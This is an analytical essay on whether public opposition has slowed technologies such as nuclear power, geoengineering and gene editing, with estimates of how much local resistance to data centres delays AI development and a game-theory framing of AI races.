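Slower growth in demand explains most of the fall in American reactor orders. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) reports that electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by about 3% a year after the oil shocks. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980, which made reactors much more expensive to build because a plant earns nothing until it opens. About 40% of the cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

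Victor Gilinsky, one of the government's nuclear regulators, had reached much the same view by January 1980. He wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that higher fuel prices had slowed the growth in electricity use, and that utilities cut their newest orders first, many of which were nuclear. He called this explanation "more mundane" than the views that activists were killing nuclear power or that it was destroying itself.

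Opposition could still have mattered by making plants more expensive. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts, a research group Grace co-founded, mainly blames safety rules, which regulators kept tightening even for half-built plants. It is unsure whether activists sought this result as a strategy or whether regulators had little reason to care if anyone built a plant.

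Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, divided the cost of a standard reactor into 61 items and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Support work, such as engineering offices and on-site supervision, accounted for 72% of the increase. They also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, which more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of that rise came from safety checks and inspectors interrupting construction, and roughly another 30% came from redesign, partly for safety. The rest came from work slowing down for other reasons, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

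The containment building makes up only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, so the 30% may not hold for the rest of the plant. Public opposition can also explain only some of the 30%, because regulators would surely have sent more inspectors after Three Mile Island even if nobody had protested.

Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, tried to isolate the effect of opposition by comparing American states, but had no direct measure of opposition. In a state whose policies were one standard deviation more liberal than average, nuclear plants cost about 21% more and took about 8% longer to build. Coal plants, which faced less hostility at the time, showed no significant difference. This suggests that the cause was specific to nuclear power, and not just that liberal states are expensive places to build. But the coal estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of the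 same size, and the number of environmental groups in a state did not clearly predict cost or construction time.

Individual projects give clearer evidence. Residents of Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, defeated a planned nuclear plant in the early 1960s. At Diablo Canyon, further down the coast, protesters worried about earthquakes. The federal government was responsible for safety, but state agencies gave the protesters many chances to intervene, and the plant opened about ten years later than planned. In Japan, the government paid fishermen, farmers and towns near proposed plants, and builders had fewer delays.

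The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 looks like a cleaner test. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) allowed for income or earlier trends and estimated that democracies each added about one fewer reactor a year after the disaster than before. In other countries the fall was about 0.3 reactors a year. They also found that some opponents had motives of their own. After Chernobyl, members of Congress voted against nuclear power more when they had received more fossil-fuel money, and British MPs sponsored by miners' unions were more likely to speak against it.

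The paper counts operating reactors, but a reactor that opened in 1986 had usually been ordered in the early 1970s. The American fleet would have stopped growing around 1990 even without Chernobyl, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors before 1979. Some of the fall that the paper attributes to the disaster must come from that earlier collapse in orders.

Opposition was decisive in Italy and probably in Germany. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, just after the Fukushima accident in Japan. After Fukushima, Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, faced large protests and a challenge from the Greens in state elections, and decided to close the country's reactors. The last ones shut in April 2023. High construction costs can't explain these closures,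 because the plants were already built. AI Impacts cites an estimate that shutting half of Germany's reactors caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

France had large protests too, but its government had launched a huge building programme without a debate in parliament, and nuclear plants came to supply about 70% of its electricity. China had 26 reactors under construction at the end of 2025, while the United States had none, according to *China powers ahead in nuclear while US reactor ambitions stall* (Aris, 2025). *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that nuclear construction costs in China had halved since 2000, helped by standard designs and domestic suppliers.

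Blocking power plants may also slow the technology itself, but only if builders would have learned something from building them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that builders learn by building, so fewer plants mean less progress towards cheap and safe ones. China's experience fits this, but Eash-Gates and colleagues found that American costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled, and that the first plant was the cheapest in three of four standard designs.

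In the United States, weak demand and high costs ended the nuclear power boom. Opposition delayed particular plants and probably made the rest more expensive, but it was not solely responsible for the lull in new projects after 1978. Americans have finished only two of the reactors they have begun building since then.

### Solar geoengineering

Resistance to solar geoengineering came much earlier in the technology's life, when it had no industry to defend it. Harvard researchers planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release a small amount of reflective particles high in the atmosphere and measure how they behaved. They first wanted to test the balloon without releasing any particles, over northern Sweden in 2021.

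In February 2021 the Sámi Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking Harvard to cancel the balloon flight. They warned of catastrophic risks and of moral hazard, meaning that hope of a technical fix might weaken efforts to cut emissions. About five weeks later Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without a flight.

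Like the supermarkets, the Space Corporation was not campaigning against the technology. It could avoid a controversy by giving up one small customer. Harrison estimates that public advocacy raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points, mainly because the cancellation came so soon after the letter. But the committee had its own doubts about going ahead before consulting the public, so the letter may have hastened a delay that would have happened anyway.

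The British project SPICE shows why timing is unreliable evidence that protest caused a delay. On 26 September 2011, its organisers postponed a test. An open letter against the test, which more than 50 organisations eventually signed, appeared later that day, so it can't have caused the postponement, although the organisers did expect opposition. When they cancelled the test in 2012, the lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. Harrison therefore gives protest a smaller role, of 10 to 30 points.

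Most scientists had also held back from studying geoengineering for decades, until a prominent researcher broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts. Computer modelling has continued since then, but no large outdoor experiments have gone ahead.

Others have been less cautious than the universities. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons in Mexico, each carrying less than ten grams of sulphur, to sell credits for the cooling. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, and the company moved its launches to the United States. An independent British researcher ran a similar project with less than $1,000 of equipment. Stardust, a company with American and Israeli founders, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop particles and the means to spread them, which it hopes to sell to governments. The same year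 a British government agency, ARIA, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the planet, including some small outdoor tests.

Opposition seems to have delayed open university experiments on geoengineering by several years, and it may have left more of the field to private companies. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, with support from people who believe that aircraft are already spraying chemicals on them.

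### Scientists who stopped themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying a new toxin or a gene from a cancer virus might escape. No violations came to light. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

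The pause worked partly because only a few laboratories could do the research, most of them relied on public grants, and everyone expected the pause to end once there were rules. It lasted about seven months. It was "slower" in one of Grace's three senses, a halt until people were confident about safety, and it hardly affected overall progress. Genentech, the first company founded on the technology, opened in 1976.

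In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents with no stake in the field to study them. The review delayed the research by about half a year, and the panel then let it proceed with a few extra precautions.

Heritable human gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that its descendants inherit the change, has stayed off limits for longer. The only scientist known to have produced babies this way is He Jiankui, who announced the birth of edited twins in China in November 2018. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

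Many countries ban the practice, so scientists' disapproval is not the only reason for the restraint. Demand is also low, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Demand could grow if editing became safe enough to offer other advantages. In 2025 the start-up Preventive announced it had raised $30 million to research embryo editing, though it promised not to use the technique unless it proved safe.

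### Resistance that failed or only delayed

Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* covers nearly six centuries of resistance to new technologies. *Why important innovations stall* (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016) lists some of the tactics he found, from rumours and slander to outright bans. Opponents called coffee "Satan's Drink" and claimed it caused sterility, and they called margarine "Bull Butter" and claimed it made men bald. Juma sorted the objections into four kinds: instinctive disgust, threatened interests, intellectual arguments, and resistance to new ways of thinking about health and food.

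Most of this resistance failed, but how long it lasted varied widely. Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close in December 1675 and gave up within two weeks. The American dairy industry got Congress to tax margarine in 1886, and the tax remained until 1950. Ottoman rulers did not license a press to print books in Turkish until 1727, more than 270 years after Gutenberg, and even then they excluded the Koran.

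Recorded music is the closest of Juma's cases to a mass refusal to work. In August 1942 the American musicians' union barred its members from making records, which they feared would replace live bands. The record companies had few substitutes, so they sold old recordings and had singers perform with choirs instead of bands. After about two years the last of the companies agreed to pay into a fund for musicians, and recording resumed. The union withheld nearly all the labour the companies needed, but it used that power to get money.

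Medical biotechnology fared better in Europe than genetically modified crops did. In 1984 the German company Hoechst applied to make human insulin with modified bacteria at a plant in Frankfurt. Greens and local residents fought the project, and in 1989 a court halted it because Germany had no law on genetic engineering. Parliament passed one the next year, but production did not start until 1998. Meanwhile, German diabetics were using insulin made abroad with modified bacteria. Opponents delayed the factory by more than a decade, but they did not keep this kind of insulin from patients, who had a strong reason to want it.

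### Two attempts to survey the cases

The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman asked in a book, "Have we ever said no?", and answered that we mostly haven't. Harrison's study answers the same question. Suleyman compared AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press. Harrison thought a better comparison was with technologies that had similar forces behind them, such as large companies or rival governments, and similar reasons for restraint. Harrison therefore studied six groups of cases in which protest might have mattered, spending two to four hours on each except modified crops, which took much longer. For each result, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest had added to its probability.

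| Result | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| European moratorium on modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
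| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs | 1–10 |

Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, acknowledges that these are one person's judgements after brief reading. The ranges are still useful because most are modest. Even in cases Harrison counts as successes, protest usually gets less than half the credit.

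In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts collects slightly different cases, in which somebody had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. It has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It lists eleven more plausible cases that it has not investigated.

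Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. AI Impacts thinks ethics boards and regulators hold back these trials because people blame an official who approves a trial that goes wrong, but hardly ever one who blocks a trial that would have gone well. Officials with that incentive don't need protests to make them block trials. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the three cases, argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that ordinary institutions can hold back one field for about 50 years while the rest of society carries on.

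### Objections to the evidence

Both surveys started from cases in which restraint seemed to have worked, so we can't use them to estimate how often it works. Heninger accepts that most technologies face no ban or crushing regulation. Juma's history has roughly the opposite problem, because many of its cases are familiar products that overcame resistance. A better test would list every technology that met organised resistance in its early years and count the outcomes. Even that list would miss some cases where restraint worked, since technologies abandoned early leave few records.

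Another objection is that the restrained technologies had too little money or military power behind them to be good evidence about AI. AI Impacts considers a version of this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but no company could collect most of that. Genetically modified crops had a rich industry behind them, including Monsanto, which was worth more than $25 billion. But worldwide sales of modified seed were only $2.3 billion in 1999. By May 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at an annual rate about twenty times that, before adjusting for inflation.

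Harrison cites nuclear weapons in reply, since their military appeal was as strong as that of any technology. Protesters in Kazakhstan forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989. But when Kazakhstan later gave up the weapons it had inherited, American money and diplomacy were much of the reason. Sweden decided against building nuclear weapons after its leaders came to doubt that a small arsenal would protect them. Harrison's own estimates for these two decisions are among the lowest in the table, so the objection that protest has done most where a technology's appeal was weak seems largely right. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that outsiders can delay a particular project, as they did with the Soviet tests.

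The third objection is that resistance often stops people from using a technology while research continues. Continued research matters less for nuclear power or crops, where the danger grows roughly with the number of reactors or fields. An AI company might build a dangerous system before selling it to anyone, and AI Impacts is very unsure how much limits on use would slow that development. SCoPEx and recombinant DNA show that outsiders and scientists can hold up research too, but both cases involved a few academic teams that depended on public goodwill much more than leading AI companies do.

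### Features that recur in the successes

In most of the successes, the builders needed someone who could refuse without losing much. The Swedish Space Corporation could do without one balloon flight, and supermarkets could buy other soya. Neither had to agree with the campaigners about the danger. The musicians, by contrast, lost their recording income for as long as they refused, which gave them a reason to settle.

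Opponents also had an easier time when the public would hardly miss the product. Shoppers gained little from genetically modified soya, and Italians could get their electricity from sources other than nuclear power. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support a treaty against them once it expected to profit from substitutes. Patients who needed insulin had far more to lose, and coffee drinkers apparently thought they did too.

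Opponents did better where many bodies could block a decision. A few European governments could hold up approvals for the whole EU, and Californian agencies could delay a reactor that federal regulators had allowed. French protesters had fewer such bodies to turn to. Shocking events often made these bodies more willing to act, even events that had little to do with the technology, such as the outbreak of mad cow disease.

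Finally, many of the technologies were either very young or already in trouble. SCoPEx was a single team's experiment, and American reactors had lost their market before most of the protests. AI is neither. It has huge revenues and its companies are eager to expand, but its data centres need permission from local governments.

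## Measuring a present case: local opposition to AI data centres

American towns and counties now refuse permission to build data centres often enough for several organisations to keep count. Their totals run to tens of billions of dollars a quarter, but a blocked data centre doesn't necessarily delay AI. To estimate the delay, we need to know whether the developer would have built the project, whether it put the computers somewhere else, how quickly a growing industry makes up the loss, and how much AI progress depends on computing.

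### Why residents object

Few of these fights are about the dangers of AI. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists the usual complaints as higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. Of the politicians who had publicly opposed a large project in their district, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats.

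Secrecy makes local opposition worse. In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, Gutierrez (2026) reviewed nearly 500 documents on seven contested projects and found that secrecy was the most consistent complaint. In Franklin Township, Indiana, a company called Deep Meadow Ventures spent almost six months seeking approval for a data centre before a resident's records request led a local reporter to discover that Google owned the company. Crowds chanted "Go away, Google!" outside the council meeting in September 2025, and Google withdrew minutes before the vote. Google would have had to wait a year to reapply if the council had refused, but withdrawing kept a three-month window for refiling, so the residents may only have postponed the project.

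### What the counts contain

Each organisation treats such cases differently. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers projects that opponents blocked or delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the next quarter. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, published a count of cancellations alone, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) breaks down that count. The news site Heatmap also counts cancellations, and Gizmodo reported Heatmap's total for 2025. A writer for The Spectator counts official rejections and restrictions but leaves out projects that developers withdrew.

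| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number | Announced value or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, in *Q1 2026* | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap, in Gizmodo | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
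| The Spectator | January–April 2026 | Rejected or restricted | More than 70 | – |

The first three rows add up to $262 billion in nine months, but this total is not meaningful, partly because it mixes delays with cancellations. In Data Center Watch's first report, which ran to March 2025, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion. More than half of the $46 billion was a single development in Prince William County, Virginia, and another $3 billion was a campus in Powhatan County that the county board had approved five months earlier. The total may also count some projects twice, since a project that opponents delay in March and block in August can appear in both Data Center Watch's figures and Relae's.

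Refiled applications can greatly inflate the total value of blocked projects. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Buckeye, Arizona, after residents objected. Three months later it announced a similar one in the same area, near the airport, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the original stayed on the blocked list and made up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion.

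The dollar values are rough as well. Relae's tracker, as Gutierrez describes it, held 46 projects by May 2026. Eleven had no usable figure for size, and Relae used a rule to estimate some of the other values. Amazon's project in Warrenton, Virginia, is listed at $39 million because only the price of the land was public. About 30% of the 46 projects had stalled, and their developers might still revive them. The tracker also drew on Data Center Watch's work, so the two counts don't independently confirm each other.

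Cancellations still rose, with Relae finding 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four more by banning data centres in their zoning codes, and developers withdrew the other five. But these counts include only the projects that opponents hurt. Heatmap's figures for 2025 are more useful because they also give the total number of planned projects. Opponents contested 99 of 770, or about 13%.

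### Projects that nobody was going to build

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that many of the projects would have failed anyway. They wrote it for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites through permits and satellite images, in response to a widely repeated claim that half of the year's new capacity would arrive late or never. The claim came from Sightline Climate, another research firm. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reported that Sightline had found 140 projects due to open in 2026 and expected 30 to 50% of them to be delayed by shortages of power and equipment and by local opposition.

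SemiAnalysis objects that Sightline's list leans towards heavily publicised projects by inexperienced developers. Announcing a data centre costs very little. Energy Abundance, for example, announced Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus whose first part would open in 2026, but satellite images show no construction and its website has little besides a contact button. By April 2026 the operator of the Texas grid had requests for more than 410 gigawatts of large new connections, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis thinks about 311 gigawatts of that is data-centre demand that doesn't exist.

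Knuhtsen and colleagues suggest a test for blocked projects. A serious developer has secured at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a source of power, and permits. Most of the proposals that residents defeat fail this test, and no supplier loses an order when a county rejects a speculative rezoning.

Over the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of North American data centre capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that the largest technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for space that they and others rent. The firm sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to dispute other people's, but the small revisions are still good evidence that opposition had hardly affected the capacity expected in 2026.

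They are much weaker evidence about 2028. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that a typical large American data centre takes 24 months to start running after it has all its major approvals. Most of the data centres that opened in 2026 therefore had permission before opposition surged. SemiAnalysis dates most speculative projects to 2028 or later, so losing them could not have changed its forecast for 2026.

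### Comparing the totals with spending

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion for 2026. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* gives a projection above $690 billion. Both figures work out to roughly $170 billion a quarter, so the $130 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter looks like three-quarters of the companies' spending in that period.

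The two figures measure different things, though. A project's announced price covers several years of building. The Carnegie paper cites estimates that computing equipment makes up 70 to 80% of the capital cost, and companies usually install it last. If a county refuses the building, the company can put that equipment in a building elsewhere. By those estimates, the $64 billion that Relae counted includes only $13 billion to $19 billion of buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, and developers had probably spent little of that when they gave up.

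Spending didn't fall. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Data Center Watch recorded more disruption in that quarter than in any other.

### Moratoria and ballot measures

A company can avoid one hostile town more easily than a hostile state. In early 2026 Data Center Watch found proposals for statewide moratoria in 14 states, from politicians of both parties. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium that would have stopped new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 2027, but the governor vetoed it in April.

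The bill would have been the first statewide ban in the country, but it would have stopped almost nothing. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers planned less than 5 megawatts in all of Maine, a quarter of the bill's threshold for a single site. They make a similar point about four Indiana counties that enacted moratoria but had no data centres.

That was in June. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to the trade news site DCD. A pause there prevents developers from applying for new projects in a place where they badly want to build, but it doesn't stop projects that already have approval.

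For the midterm elections of November 2026, Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relays a count of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found only one result that favoured the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Elsewhere voters banned construction or halted planned facilities. Overall, 77% of voters sided against data centres.

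Citizens' initiatives put more than half of these measures on the ballot, so the vote took place mainly where opponents had already organised. Still, Gallup found that 70% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, which suggests these towns are not very unusual. The effect of the votes on computing depends on how many of the towns had a serious project to lose.

Texas would matter more than any of them, because American projects tend to move fastest in places like it. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Some members of Congress want a national moratorium, which would prevent developers from moving projects to friendlier counties.

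### Whether refused projects simply move

Suppose, as an illustration, that a data centre needs five approvals: a rezoning, a site plan, an air permit, a water agreement and a power connection. Each has a 90% chance of going through, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

Opponents who can make each decision only slightly doubtful will therefore stop four projects in ten. But a developer that wants one data centre can apply at three such sites, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

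1 − (1 − 0.59)³ ≈ 0.93, or 93%.

If the developer tries one site at a time and each failure wastes a year, it loses about eight months on average. Trying all three at once avoids nearly all of that delay, but the developer may pay for land options and lawyers it doesn't need.

The 93% depends on the refusals being independent. If all the sites succeed or fail together, because the same election or electricity bill shapes opinion everywhere, three sites are no better than one and the chance stays at 59%. Reality is probably somewhere in between. If there is a one-in-five chance of a public mood so hostile that no site gets through, and each site still has a 59% chance overall, three sites give a 79% chance of at least one success. The risk that every site fails is then 21%, three times the 7% under independence, and adding more sites cannot bring it below 20%.

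Correlation between the five decisions at a single site has the opposite effect. A county that likes a project may approve everything, and if all five decisions always went the same way, the project's chance of approval would rise from 59% to 90%. So a developer does best where officials within each county agree but counties differ.

Lower odds at each step also compound. If every approval has an 80% chance, a site succeeds only 33% of the time, and the developer needs seven sites to get back to a 93% chance that at least one is approved.

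Large companies already follow the strategy that the three-site sum supports. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they hold land in many places at once. When a vote looks risky, a company withdraws, then refiles a smaller design or moves to a friendlier county. DC Blox withdrew a proposal near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024. Three months later it announced a building a third of the size on part of the same property that needed no rezoning, though the county still had to approve the site plan. The market as a whole also shifts between regions. Vincent (2026), in *Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch*, reported that Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia for construction in the first half of 2026.

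Equipment shortages are another reason to expect little overall loss. Buyers wait three to four years for some electrical equipment, and if one drops out, the next in line takes its slot. As long as transformers are scarcer than sites, blocking a site changes where the transformers go but leaves the total number of working data centres about the same.

The argument that delay accumulates starts with the shortage of alternatives. The same market survey found only 1.4% of space vacant in the main American markets, so a company that loses a site can't simply rent a finished building. Waits for a grid connection have reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, which makes a site with power hard to replace. Refusals also seem to spread. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026. SemiAnalysis says developers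 withdraw before a vote partly so that other counties can't cite a public rejection, a precaution developers wouldn't need if counties decided independently.

Opponents have also learned to keep fighting after a decision. Warrenton's council approved Amazon's data centre by four votes to three in 2023. The next year, voters removed all the members who had supported it. The new council reversed the approval, and a court ruled the permit illegal. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, a developer applied to build a data centre with its own enormous gas plant. The board refused to let the company withdraw its application and then voted it down, which according to Gutierrez ruled out a free resubmission. States can take such powers back from local governments, as West Virginia partly did in 2025, and developers have sued local governments that refused them, Fortune reports.

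Project Jupiter, a campus planned for Oracle in southern New Mexico, is the best example of opposition slowing a serious, well-funded project. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029. The developers had tried to power it with two gas plants, each designed to emit just under the level that triggers stricter pollution rules. In March 2026 the state refused a route across its land for the gas pipeline. Three days later its environmental regulators postponed their decision on the plants, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developers' intention to change their plans. In May federal regulators began a full review of the pipeline. Organised opposition slowed every step, according to SemiAnalysis, but the campus would have been late anyway because it had no gas.

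### Turning lost capacity into months

The power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Computing capacity doubles faster, but power is the better measure here because residents are refusing developers a site with power.

If capacity doubles every *T* months, a one-off loss of a share *x* sets it back by

delay = *T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *x*))

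If capacity doubles every ten months (*T* = 10), losing 10% of it delays the industry by about a month and a half. Losing half delays it by ten months, because the industry has to repeat one doubling. Large losses can therefore have small effects in a boom, though these figures are only illustrations.

A lasting reduction in the growth rate, by contrast, causes a delay that keeps growing. Suppose opposition raises the doubling time from ten months to twelve. An eightfold increase then takes 36 months instead of 30, and after five years the industry has half the capacity it would otherwise have had. To achieve this, opponents would have to prevent almost a quarter of new capacity from being built every year, not counting projects that developers moved elsewhere.

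Epoch AI's figure describes record-breaking sites, so most local opposition may not affect it. Residents could block 40 ordinary data centres without changing the record, but delaying one giant campus could interrupt its growth. The industry's total capacity may also grow at a different rate.

### How much computing limits progress

Time clearly matters to builders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and estimated that opening a year late would cost its owner about $543 million, more than 5% of the site's lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. A company facing a year's delay over residents' bills could therefore offer them a lot of money and still lose less than it would from the delay, much as the record companies eventually paid the musicians. The paper's timelines may understate how long opposition delays projects,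 since they leave out early land permitting, where most local fights happen.

But the $543 million measures lost income, and a data centre that serves customers can be very profitable without speeding up development of the next AI system. According to the paper, 100 megawatts is no longer enough for the biggest training runs.

In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Renting chips takes almost no time and buying tens of thousands takes about six months, but a very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push that to about 2035. Epoch AI therefore expected AI progress to slow, because models' abilities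 closely track the computing power behind them and researchers with less of it can run fewer experiments.

If so, local opposition lengthens a wait that is already growing. But companies can shorten it. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus cluster in a converted warehouse in 122 days, when one to two years would be normal. Companies can also apply for permits before they have raised the money. And for a year or two, they can make up for scarce computing by devoting a larger share of it to training, so that customers feel the shortage before researchers do.

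In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to expect local opposition to have even less effect. He wrote that better algorithms, rather than more computing, had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Local opposition can't directly block better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computing than outsiders had assumed. Yet Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since people find better algorithms by running experiments. A shortage of data centres would therefore slow progress on algorithms too, but later and less visibly.

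The disagreement matters a lot if the slowdown lasts. Lengthening the doubling time of computing power from ten months to twelve cuts its growth rate by a sixth. If computing power drives a third of progress and algorithms improve at the same rate regardless, a ten-year project takes about seven months longer. If algorithms depend on computing power so heavily that both slow by the same proportion, the project takes two years longer.

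### From cancelled projects to days of delay

Heatmap's count for 2025 is the easiest to convert into months of delay, because it is in gigawatts and excludes projects that were only delayed. Sightline expected about 12 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2026, so the 4.7 gigawatts of cancelled projects equal 39% of a year's additions. If capacity doubles every ten months, a year's additions make up about 56% of the total at the end of that year. The cancellations could therefore have removed at most 39% of 56%, or 22%, of total capacity. By the formula, that is a delay of about three and a half months.

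This assumes that developers would have built every project and moved none of them. If they would have built only a third, and moved two-thirds of those elsewhere, the delay falls to eleven days. If computing drives only a third of progress, AI arrives between four days and five weeks later. The true figure could well be near the bottom of that range, because SemiAnalysis thinks Sightline missed many real projects, and because most of the cancelled ones would have opened in later years, when 4.7 gigawatts will be a smaller share of the total.

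Nearly all of the range comes from the guesses about how many projects were real and how many moved, so a more careful count of cancellations would hardly narrow it. Someone could replace those guesses by following the 25 developers for a few years and recording what each built instead.

Residents worried about water or electricity bills can stop particular data centres, and they have helped to delay at least one major AI campus, probably by more than a year. Nobody has yet shown that they have slowed AI as a whole. It is too early to rule out a larger effect, because the refusals of 2026 will mostly affect capacity due in 2028 and after. Lower forecasts for 2028 would be the first sign of such an effect, especially if companies had chips and money but nowhere to use them.

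## Testing whether the delay falls on every builder or only on some

When a county in Virginia turns down a data centre, an American company has to wait and its Chinese rivals don't. Friction is common if it falls on every builder alike, and one-sided if it falls on only some. The same friction can be both, depending on which builders are compared. If counties all over the United States refused data centres, so that companies could no longer move a project to a county that would accept it, the friction would be common among American companies but one-sided between the United States and China.

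We have to specify which race we mean before we can say whether a delay falls on every builder or only on some. If it falls only on some, we also have to work out what any rival that isn't delayed does next, since it may stop too or may win.

### Adding friction to two simple games

Grace uses two games to ask whether AI is really an arms race. In both, each player owns things worth 10 units and decides whether to build, which costs 1 unit. In the arms race game, a player who builds while the other doesn't takes everything the other owns. If both build, neither takes anything. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

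| Arms race | B builds | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| A abstains | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building. A gets 9 instead of 0 if B abstains, and −1 instead of −10 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and each loses 1, though both would have preferred that nobody built.

In the other game, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys everything both players own. If there is no disaster, the rules of the arms race apply. A lone builder loses 1 by building and is then equally likely to lose 10 or win 10, which averages −1. The player who abstained loses 10, either to the disaster or to the builder. If both build, each loses 1 by building and has a 50% chance of losing another 10, which averages −6.

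| Risky race | B builds | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| A abstains | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now each player prefers to do what the other does. If B builds, A prefers to build too, because −6 is better than −10, and if B abstains, A prefers to abstain.

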